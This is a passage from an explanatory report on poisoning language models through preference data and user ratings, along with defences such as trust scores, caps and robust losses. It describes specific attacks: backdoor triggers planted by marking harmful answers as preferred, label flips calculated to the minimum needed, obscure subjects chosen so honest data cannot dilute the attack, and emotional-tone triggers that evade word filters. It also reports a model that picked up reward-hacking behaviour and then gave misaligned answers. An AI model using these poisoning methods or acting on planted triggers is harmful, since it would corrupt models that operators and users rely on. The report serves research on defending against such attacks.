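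Under DPO, the rate rose from 5% to 11%, a gain of six percentage points, compared with 46 to 60 points under KTO, so the researchers' description of the results as comparable is hard to accept. They kept the DPO settings as close as possible to those for KTO, and different settings might produce a stronger effect. On this evidence, the attack works mainly with KTO, and an operator can't assume that another method is either safe or equally vulnerable.

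The researchers did not test any commercial systems. Companies usually combine several rewards and filter their data, and the researchers acknowledge that private filters may already stop the attack. Many companies also use the ratings to train a reward model, which then trains the chat model. The attacker would then have to mislead the reward model first, and its errors would have to persist through further training on answers the attacker never rated.

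The test model was small, and it is unclear whether the results overstate the danger to larger ones. A weak model is easier to steer towards a false headline, as the 34% baseline suggests, but larger models can also learn planted behaviour more easily. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) cites research in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden harmful behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. That research did not use an ordinary user's ratings, so the comparison is indirect.

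Hillel and colleagues presented the revised work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and had already told large providers about the problem. The evidence best supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, under some training methods, ratings on a model's own answers can change which factual claims the model gives a higher probability, including in conversations the attacker didn't take part in.

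### Attacks by annotators and data suppliers

Earlier experiments gave the attacker more access and often got stronger results. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Their trigger was a secret word, and when a prompt contained it, the model complied with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. An attacker who can alter preference data can plant such a backdoor by adding the trigger to some prompts and marking the more harmful answer as the better one.

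*Best-of-Venom* (2024), by Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues, described how an attacker who could add complete preference records, including the answers, could make a model speak more favourably of a chosen subject. A company could use such an attack to promote its own product.

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 1–5% of the data was enough in this line of work, which includes both of these attacks. The main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment used 10%, but the researchers chose that figure in advance and the attacks had different goals, so the difference doesn't mean that an ordinary user needs to poison at least twice as much.

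*PoisonBench* (2024), a set of tests by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, compared many models under two kinds of attack. One made them mention a chosen brand or politician, and the other made them less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appeared. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the share of records that were poisoned, with no single threshold at which attacks began to work. Going from 0.1% to 1% would therefore do about as much as going from 1% to 10%, so the first few poisoned records are the most useful to an attacker. Models also reacted to variations on the trigger not seen in training, which makes it harder to find a backdoor by testing for one exact phrase.

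An attacker can do damage without writing anything. In *RLHFPoison* (2024), the attacker only reversed which of two answers counted as better. Reversing carefully chosen comparisons made the model write longer answers without weakening its safety training. Longer answers cost more to produce, so this could harm an operator financially while looking like a harmless change of style. In another version, the answers became longer only when the question contained a trigger word.

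Rare trigger words are of limited use to an attacker because an operator can search for them and ordinary users seldom type them. Dutta and colleagues used emotional tone as the trigger instead. They tried to make a model give harmful answers when a request was both violent and angry in tone, and behave normally otherwise. Their attacker has an annotator's access and can alter a small part of the preference data. In their experiments, the backdoor carried over to angry phrases that weren't in the training data better than earlier methods did. A filter that looks for particular words would be unlikely to find it.

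### How many labels must an attacker flip?

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) analyses an attacker who can reverse labels in an existing dataset but can't add or rewrite anything. It studies a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores each answer by adding up weighted features, such as its length or whether it quotes a contract.

In this simplified model, reversing a label changes the training gradient, the direction in which the data push the model, by a fixed amount. The amount doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. An attacker who knows the dataset can therefore calculate the effect of each flip in advance, and then look for a set of flips that together push the model to the desired behaviour. The number of flips must be at least

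$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}.$$

Here $g^\dagger$ is the gradient that the unaltered data would produce in a model that already behaved as the attacker wants. Its length, $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$, measures how strongly the unaltered labels would pull the model away from that behaviour. The denominator is the largest change one flip can make, and $\beta$ is the constant in the DPO loss.

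Suppose, as an idealised example, that 1,000 comparisons all concern whether a summary should quote the notice clause, and raters always prefer that it does. An attacker who wants training to leave the model unchanged on this point must flip 500 labels, so that the two sides cancel out. If only ten comparisons concern the notice clause and the other 990 involve unrelated features, the attacker needs to flip only five labels, or 0.5% of the dataset. The unrelated comparisons do not dilute the attack, because the attacker only has to counter the honest labels on the notice clause.

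This agrees with the weakness in the headline experiment, where the ordinary examples were about other things. It also limits an attacker who can only flip labels, because they can't introduce a subject that nobody has compared answers about. A user in *LLM Hypnosis* can do so by starting a conversation about an imaginary animal.

If the honest data on a subject double, the attacker needs about twice as many flips to outweigh them. This theoretical result differs from Anthropic's result for documents, where the number needed stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical analysis of attackers who add new preference pairs, which found that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the original dataset.

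The theory gives a minimum number of flips for each goal, but no percentage that applies to every dataset. It also assumes a very capable attacker, whereas a single paid rater sees only an assigned batch and can't choose the most useful comparisons from everyone else's work. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, and some goals can't be achieved by any set of flips. In more realistic models, the effect of a flip changes as training proceeds, so an attacker couldn't simply add up the effects. The experiments used artificial data and a public preference dataset, not a deployed chatbot.

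### Has anyone attacked a deployed model this way?

There appears to be no public record of anyone using ratings to poison a deployed chat model. Neither Tay nor the GPT-4o update qualifies. Microsoft never publicly established that the attack on Tay changed what the system had learned, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o's users were coordinating to make it flatter people.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An essay quoted in Schneier's *On the Poisoning of LLMs* (2023) argued that attackers could have been poisoning ChatGPT for months without outsiders knowing, because OpenAI didn't disclose how it checked its training data. Companies have since published more about how they use feedback, but outsiders still can't inspect the ratings. In the experiments, poisoning left general test scores almost unchanged, so even the operator might not notice a successful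 attack on a narrow subject.

Several campaigns in 2026 show that people want to corrupt AI systems. Poison Fountain, which began in January, gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's stated aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies. If so, some might have much better access to training data than an ordinary user, but the project itself targets the public web.

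In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a wider movement to corrupt chatbots. A Reddit group devoted to the idea was created in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. They write their false stories as personal accounts because AI companies value that kind of text.

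Some of these successes may not involve training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, which leading chatbots were repeating within 24 hours. That is too fast for an ordinary training cycle, so despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search, which put the false claim in their context. Removing the page from the search results would have been enough to stop them repeating it.

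Businesses also have a motive to manipulate text on the web. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* describes marketers' fear that rivals will plant bad reviews and misleading comparisons on forums and review sites, hoping AI search tools will repeat them.

A commercial attacker may still have more use for ratings than a protester does. Protesters want to make models worse in general, but the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* left general ability intact. A company that wants a chatbot to disparage one competitor needs only a narrow change, preferably one that nobody notices. However, it would have to wait for the operator to train on the ratings and release a new model, without knowing whether its ratings had passed the filters. Publishing a web page is much easier, and the hot-dog ranking took the writer 20 minutes.

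## Limiting the influence of unreliable and malicious users

A filter that checks only conversation content can't detect a false rating of a harmless conversation. To find false ratings, an operator also has to look at who gave them and what else those people have rated.

Suppose a chatbot's summary of an employment contract correctly gives the notice period as 30 days, and three users press thumbs-down. One is careless and hits the wrong button while scrolling. Another is malicious, works for a rival product and wants the chatbot to get employment contracts wrong. The third is an employment lawyer who presses it because the summary leaves out a clause that doubles the notice period after five years, an omission most users wouldn't notice.

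An operator could give each user a disagreement score, the share of their ratings that differ from what other users' ratings would predict. Suppose a careless user, a malicious user and a lawyer have each rated 20 answers and disagree with the prediction on six, for a score of 30%. The careless user's six mistakes are spread across many topics. The malicious user rated 14 answers honestly and lied about the six on employment contracts. The lawyer's six disagreements are also about employment contracts, because the lawyer knows more about them than other users do. The operator therefore can't tell the lawyer from the malicious user by score or topic.

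Showing people the same answer twice would help identify the careless user, who will often contradict the earlier rating, but it would not distinguish the liar from the lawyer, because both will be consistent. Checking the contract would show that the lawyer is right, but only because the complaint is about a fact. If the lawyer had found the summary too chatty, there would be nothing to check. Mistaking one kind of user for another matters because their ratings need different treatment. Careless errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a liar's ratings should be removed, and the lawyer's should be kept because they may be the most useful in the dataset.

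### Meta's SafetyMix experiment

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) reports the founding experiment on this problem. It uses a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which users submit messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a small classifier learns from the labels. The messages came from paid workers and had known correct labels. The researchers divided them among invented users, about ten messages each, and changed some of the labels to imitate several types of troll. Each training set had 200 messages, half of them from trolls. The test set had 1,000 correctly labelled messages, and safe and unsafe messages counted equally in the score, so guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

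The main filters all start by splitting the training data into parts, training a model on all but one part, and using it to predict the labels in the part left out. Removal by example drops a record if the prediction and the user's label differ. Removal by user drops everything from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. The combined filter drops the worst users and then any remaining records whose labels don't match the predictions.

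| Type of troll | Behaviour | No filter | By example | By user | By both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Messages that are hard to classify, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
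| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Submits only unsafe messages that are hard to spot, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |
| No trolls | – | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

Against standard trolls, the combined filter cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect removal would achieve. Removing whole users worked less well than removing single records, because even a standard troll labels a fifth of messages correctly. With no trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate by about one percentage point.

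The combined filter removed 83% of the standard trolls' wrong labels, but it also discarded a lot of good data. Only 54% of the records it removed had wrong labels. In a set of 200 records with 80 wrong labels, the filter would remove about 66 wrong ones and 57 correct ones. The remaining 77 records would include about 14 wrong labels, or 18%, compared with 40% at the start. An operator with millions of ratings could accept this loss, but it would be serious for a topic that few people rate.

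All the filters failed against gaslight trolls, and most did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contain no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages. A filter trained on such data can learn the trolls' labels and then reject those of honest users. Of the records that removal by example discarded, 71% had correct labels, and the method found only 12% of the mislabelled records.

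Removal by user produced the classifier with the highest error rate in the table, even though everything it removed came from gaslight trolls and it found 63% of their records. Evidently, finding trolls accurately doesn't guarantee a better model. The gaslight case is the most relevant to ratings of live chats, because an attacker can choose a subject that nobody else has rated, like the imaginary animals in *LLM Hypnosis*.

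SafetyMix includes careless and malicious users, but nobody like the lawyer. Its honest users always give the correct label, so any other label is an error or a lie. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a filter removes feedback from people with unusual but reasonable views. It also has a much higher share of trolls than most operators would expect.

### A softer trust score

Ju and colleagues also tried a filter that considers a user's history without making a single decision about the whole person. It gives each record $x$ a trust score:

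$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the user's other records}).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the record's own credibility, the probability that the prediction model assigns to the label the user chose. The function $g$ averages the credibility of the user's other records, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the record itself has.

Suppose a user's thumbs-down has a credibility of 0.6 and the user's other ratings average 0.3. With equal weights, the score is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. An operator who removes everything below 0.5 would remove this rating, even though its own credibility is above the threshold. A good record can also keep a surprising rating from being removed. If the lawyer's thumbs-down has a credibility of 0.3 but the lawyer's other ratings average 0.8, the score is 0.55 and the rating stays.

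The choice of $\alpha$ can determine whether a rating is kept, because a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the rating itself and less to the user who gave it. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the first user's thumbs-down would score 0.54 and be kept, while the lawyer's would score 0.40 and be removed.

On SafetyMix, this filter reduced the error rate to 15% with standard trolls and did no harm when there were no trolls. But it found only 6% of the wrong labels from trolls who marked everything safe, because those trolls are right about every safe message, which gives them a good average.

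The score also requires several records from each user. SafetyMix users had about ten each, whereas the Google study received roughly one rating for every two developers. Someone with a single rating has no other records to average, so an operator has to choose a default score. A high default lets an attacker use a new account for every rating, but a low one discounts the ratings of most honest users.

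### Real messages and real thumbs

Ju and colleagues then studied conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of sampled user messages to be poor, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. About 42% of the poor messages, or 13% of all sampled messages, were rude or inappropriate. In a test on 527 messages, the trust score identified the poor ones better than a filter that assessed each message separately.

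These figures describe what people typed to the chatbot, not how they rated its answers, so they don't mean that 31% of ratings were false. Xu and colleagues later examined the ratings themselves. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and compared crowdworkers' verdicts on the chatbot's replies in the two kinds of conversation:

| Replies that crowdworkers called good | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
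|---|---|---|
| User gave a thumbs-up | 92% | 81% |
| User gave no rating | 85% | 77% |
| User marked the reply nonsensical | 54% | 48% |

Adversarial users' ratings were nearly as informative as ordinary users' ratings. The difference between replies they liked and replies they marked nonsensical was 33 percentage points, compared with 37 for ordinary users. Many people who insult a chatbot apparently still rate it honestly, so excluding them for rudeness would discard useful feedback.

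Xu and colleagues also applied removal by user to about 94,000 real thumbs ratings. A reward model trained on all of them correctly classified 80.7% of replies as good or bad, and filtering the ratings raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 judgements from paid crowdworkers instead gave an accuracy of 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised it only to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours paid annotation, because annotators also supplied the correct answers for the test. Even so, an operator with a limited budget would probably gain more from buying some careful labels than from perfecting its filter for trolls.

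### Should an operator discard disagreement?

The filters above treat disagreement as a warning sign. Nie and colleagues tested whether removing it improves a reward model. They had three trained annotators independently choose the more engaging of two replies, and then trained reward models on different selections of the same labels:

| Training data | Accuracy on one random annotator's choices | Accuracy on unanimous choices |
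|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only pairs with unanimous choices | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random annotator's label for each pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on unanimous choices was no better than training on one annotator's label for each pair (70.9% against 71.0%). The single labels would also cost a third as much to collect, since each pair needs one review instead of three. Agreement mattered much more for testing. Training improved accuracy by about four points when tested on unanimous choices, but the improvement was barely distinguishable from noise when tested on single choices.

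The unanimous set was smaller, so the loss of data may have offset any benefit from cleaner labels. The result also concerns taste, and Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Their annotators were trained workers with no obvious reason to lie.

Removing disagreement can also distort a genuine difference of opinion. If 73% of people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 1. Three independent annotators would all choose $A$ about 39% of the time ($0.73^3$) and all choose $B$ about 2% of the time ($0.27^3$). Among these unanimous cases, 95% favour $A$, which corresponds to a gap of 3. If the operator keeps only those cases, preference tuning will push the model towards $A$ far more strongly than people's views justify. For matters of taste, it seems better to keep conflicting labels in training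 and save unanimous ones for testing. For facts, such as the length of a notice period, it is better to check the source than to count annotators' votes.

### Caps on each user's influence

An operator can cap how many records each account contributes without having to guess anyone's motives. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply the 200 poisoned examples in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment.

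A cap on labels per account gives more protection to subjects with more honest ratings. In the simplified model of Yang and colleagues, a user who can add labels but not reverse other people's would need about 1,000 to cancel out 1,000 unanimous comparisons about the notice clause. With a cap of ten labels per account, that would take 100 accounts. If there were only ten honest comparisons about the clause, one account would be enough.

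An operator could also limit each user's share of the ratings on a topic. With a limit of 5%, at least 20 people would have to rate a topic before the operator could train on it. This would protect obscure subjects, such as a small local company, but many of them would have too few raters to be used for training. The 3% cap in Meta's pipeline serves a different purpose, since it applies to chat characters and one person can talk to many characters.

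A person can get around a cap on ratings per account by opening more accounts, so caps work best where opening an account costs money or requires identification. Caps also reduce the influence of honest users who submit many ratings. If a lawyer carefully rates 200 contract summaries, a cap of five discards 195 of those ratings.

Caps and trust scores both require the operator to know which records came from the same person, which conflicts with the practice of detaching conversations from user IDs before training. The operator could count each person's records before removing the IDs, or replace each ID with a random code. But a code that links all of one person's conversations makes that person easier to identify.

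### Losses that expect some wrong labels

Instead of finding the wrong labels, a developer can estimate how common they are and correct for them during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, in this way. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a label is the wrong way round. If $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss when the record gives $w$ as the preferred answer and $l$ as the rejected one, the robust loss is

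$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The formula subtracts a small part of the loss the opposite label would have produced. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the model favours the better answer by a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 with the correct label and 1.313 with the wrong one. The robust loss is $(0.9 \times 0.313 - 0.1 \times 1.313)/0.8 = 0.188$ with the correct label and 1.438 with the wrong one. Since 90% of labels are correct, the average robust loss is $0.9 \times 0.188 + 0.1 \times 1.438 = 0.313$, the same as the ordinary loss would be if every label were correct.

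The correction works on average but not for each record, because it strengthens the push from every label, including the wrong ones. In this example, a wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction about 17% harder than it would under ordinary DPO. With enough records, the extra push from correct labels more than makes up for this. According to the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, the method needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO would need with perfect labels, which is 1.6 times as much if 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times as much if 40% are.

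To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the preference labels at random, then trained GPT-2 Large, a small older model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Another model scored how positive the continuations were, from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, while the robust version averaged 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. However, the test used only random reversals, which are the kind of error the formula assumes.

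The formula assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, that the errors are random, and that the developer knows the error rate, which in practice they would have to estimate by trying several values. These assumptions are reasonable for people who press the wrong button, but not for an attacker. Suppose 1% of a million labels are wrong overall, but 80 of the 100 labels about one company are. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01, the robust loss is almost identical to ordinary DPO, so training still favours the false answers about that company. Raising $\varepsilon$ wouldn't help, because the method requires it to be below one half and 80% of the labels about the company are false. When most of the labels are false, developers can't tell from the labels alone which side is right.

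### Rules that remove the gain from lying

Some people lie in their ratings to get a model that suits them better, not to damage it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether an operator could combine ratings in a strategyproof way, meaning that each rater does at least as well by being honest as by lying, whatever the others report. This work is separate from the method for learning from users' next messages.

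In one of their examples, adapted here to contract summaries, one rater cares only about precision and another only about plain wording. Summary A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while summary B scores 0.75 on precision and 0 on plain wording. If both raters are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so a rule that maximises the total chooses A. If the first rater pretends to hate plain wording as much as they like precision, A appears to be worth nothing to them and its total falls to 0.5. B's total is still 0.75, so the rule chooses B, which raises the first rater's real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the other rater's from 0.5 to zero.

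Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case for one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The rater exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about, which does the rater no harm but changes which policy the method selects.

Preventing this completely has a high price. If $k$ people give ratings and $\mathcal{W}$ is their average satisfaction with a policy, then for any strategyproof method there are cases in which

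$$\frac{\mathcal{W}(\text{policy chosen})}{\mathcal{W}(\text{best policy})} \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

With ten raters, the method may achieve only a tenth of the possible satisfaction, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on a result about voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can do badly, since everyone else may disagree with that person or nobody may like either option. This is a worst case, so an ordinary group of raters could do much better.

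Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule that, under certain assumptions, leaves raters little to gain by lying. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as length or plain wording, and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five people's values for plain wording are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and the median are both 3. If the last person claims 100, the mean rises to 22 but the median is still 3. The rule also allows for uncertainty by judging each policy on the least favourable medians that are consistent with the data.

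With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each rater, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The result can also fall short of the best policy by an amount that grows with

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second unless each rater also gives many more ratings. The guarantee therefore suits a small panel of paid annotators far better than a chatbot with millions of users who each press a button once or twice. With 10 features, 1,000 raters and 100 comparisons each, the first term is 0.1 and the second is about 316, so the guarantee is meaningless. The theory also assumes that the operator chooses the comparisons, whereas live users choose their own prompts. It further requires that the model can have any combination of features, for example that it can become more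 precise without becoming less plain.

Using the median can also disadvantage honest people with unusual views. Suppose three users slightly dislike legal citations, with a value of −1 each, and two lawyers value them at 5. The mean is 1.4, so a rule based on averages would include citations. The median is −1, so a rule based on the median would leave them out. The median limits the influence of extreme values, whether they are exaggerated or sincere. It also fails if one person controls more than half the accounts, because that person can set it to any value.

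### Does adding clean data protect the model?

Collecting many honest ratings doesn't necessarily stop bad ones from influencing the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, thousands of ratings on unrelated subjects didn't neutralise the attack. Larger experiments with other kinds of training data also suggest that the share of bad data can be a poor measure of the danger.

The study of poisoned documents that Fortune reported was *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the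 largest model's.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, however many clean steps come in between. The order can matter, though, as a separate experiment found that a long period of clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

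The attacker in these experiments writes the text that the model learns to imitate, while a live user can only steer and rate the model's own answers. The trigger is a phrase that appears in no honest example, so the clean data don't counteract it, whereas honest ratings on a popular subject can counteract an attacker's. Results on preference data are less alarming. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to create a backdoor that worked for all harmful requests.

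Clean data can even make poisoning more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request began with the user name Michael, and none of the lists contained a German word. After the researchers trained the original model on these lists, it still never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests with other names or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long had no such effect.

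A plausible explanation is that the poisoned lists on their own are ambiguous. The German influence could belong to the number task or to the name, since the two always occur together, and training attributes it to the task. Ordinary lists rule out the task, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share $L$ of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary chats that mention the name:

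$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ represents the model's resistance to attributing the behaviour to the task, and $c$ represents its resistance to attributing it to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values ($a=50$, $c=1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

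The experiments broadly agree with the formula. Replacing all the ordinary lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, as did removing the names from the data. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn to answer in German.

The effect also occurred with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading script, each with an instruction that made passing the script the only goal. The model then gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when that instruction was present. The rate rose to 15.7% when the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were the model's own honest answers under a normal instruction. An operator who tested the suspicious records separately could have concluded they were almost harmless.

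These experiments used small models that learned by imitating text, and the researchers designed the poisoned data. It isn't known whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce the same effect. If they can, an attacker might consistently reward false claims about one company, and honest ratings of answers about other companies could then teach the model to make false claims only about that one.

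Honest ratings about the targeted company should counteract the malicious ones. An example that contains the name but not the unwanted behaviour adds to $c$ in the formula, and adding 5,000 such examples to the mixture above would reduce $L$ from 76% to 42%. An operator worried about a particular subject should therefore collect honest ratings on that subject, not just more ratings overall, and test the model after training it on the complete mixture.

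## Removing the effect of data the model has already learned

Some false ratings will get past even careful filters. Suppose an operator finds in June that a group of accounts spent the spring giving a thumbs-up to contract summaries with the wrong notice period. The operator deletes the accounts' conversations and ratings the same day. This keeps the records out of future training runs but doesn't remove their influence on existing models, as *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out.

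### Where a deleted rating survives

In a pipeline like Meta's, a false thumbs-up can help to train a reward model, which then scores "60 days" a little higher than it should. Training the policy with that reward model shifts the policy's weights towards the wrong answer. The policy also generates candidate answers for the next version's training set, and the reward model's scores determine which ones are kept. By the next release, the training set may contain wrong notice periods that the policy generated, with no link to the account that gave the thumbs-up.

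| Where the influence remains | What it looks like | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored datasets | The conversation and its rating | Delete every copy |
| Reward model | Slightly wrong scores | Train it again without the rating |
| Policy | Slightly wrong probabilities | Train it again from an earlier checkpoint, with a repaired reward model |
| Answers the policy wrote | Ordinary text | Delete them and generate new ones |
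| Later models trained on those answers | A habit with no obvious cause | Retrain them too |

If an operator repairs the policy but keeps the old reward model, the next training run will bring the error back. To avoid this, the operator needs lineage records that list, for each checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint it started from and the datasets and reward models used to train it. The records should also list which model wrote each generated answer.

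Reading the generated answers is no substitute for such records. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that never mentions the trait, as with the number lists that taught a model to answer in German. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Paraphrases written by a model that favoured dolphins raised the preference for dolphins in a model trained on them by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Filtering by content would not have prevented this, but tracking which model wrote each text might have.

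The evidence for subliminal learning so far comes mostly from pairs of models with the same origin. Such pairs are common when a company trains one version of a model on the output of the last. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, companies that update all of a model's weights have less reason to worry about the effect.

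### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit through several models in unusual detail. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

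Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses that used the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT users could choose this personality at the time, and its instructions told the model to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses ($\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$).

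Playful instructions could explain some of this habit, but not why it grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, though from a much lower level without them. The habit had apparently spread through the shared weights, much as the false claims did in *LLM Hypnosis*.

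Reusing the model's answers as training data then reinforced the habit. Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often, and some of these answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that rejected every example with a frog in it would mainly have discarded good examples.

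OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without it.

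The faulty reward in this case was OpenAI's own rather than the result of bad user ratings, but the route from a reward to later models is the same. The evidence that the reward started the habit is good but not conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without it. OpenAI also had two advantages it wouldn't have with most faults, since "goblin" is easy to search for and most of the mentions came from a single setting.

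### Tracing a habit that has no telltale word

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a more serious fault in OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. The model refused harmful requests, but complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Searching the training data for a single word would not reveal the cause.

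The method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. Xiao and Aranguri took the model from before preference tuning and gave it 150 harmful requests, each once with a compliant answer and once with a refusal. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction for the unwanted change. They calculated a similar direction for each of the 378,341 preference pairs by subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, then flagged the pairs whose direction closely matched that of the unwanted change. Many of these were mislabelled, with a harmful answer preferred to a refusal. The errors were accidental. An automated process had collected answers from 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them.

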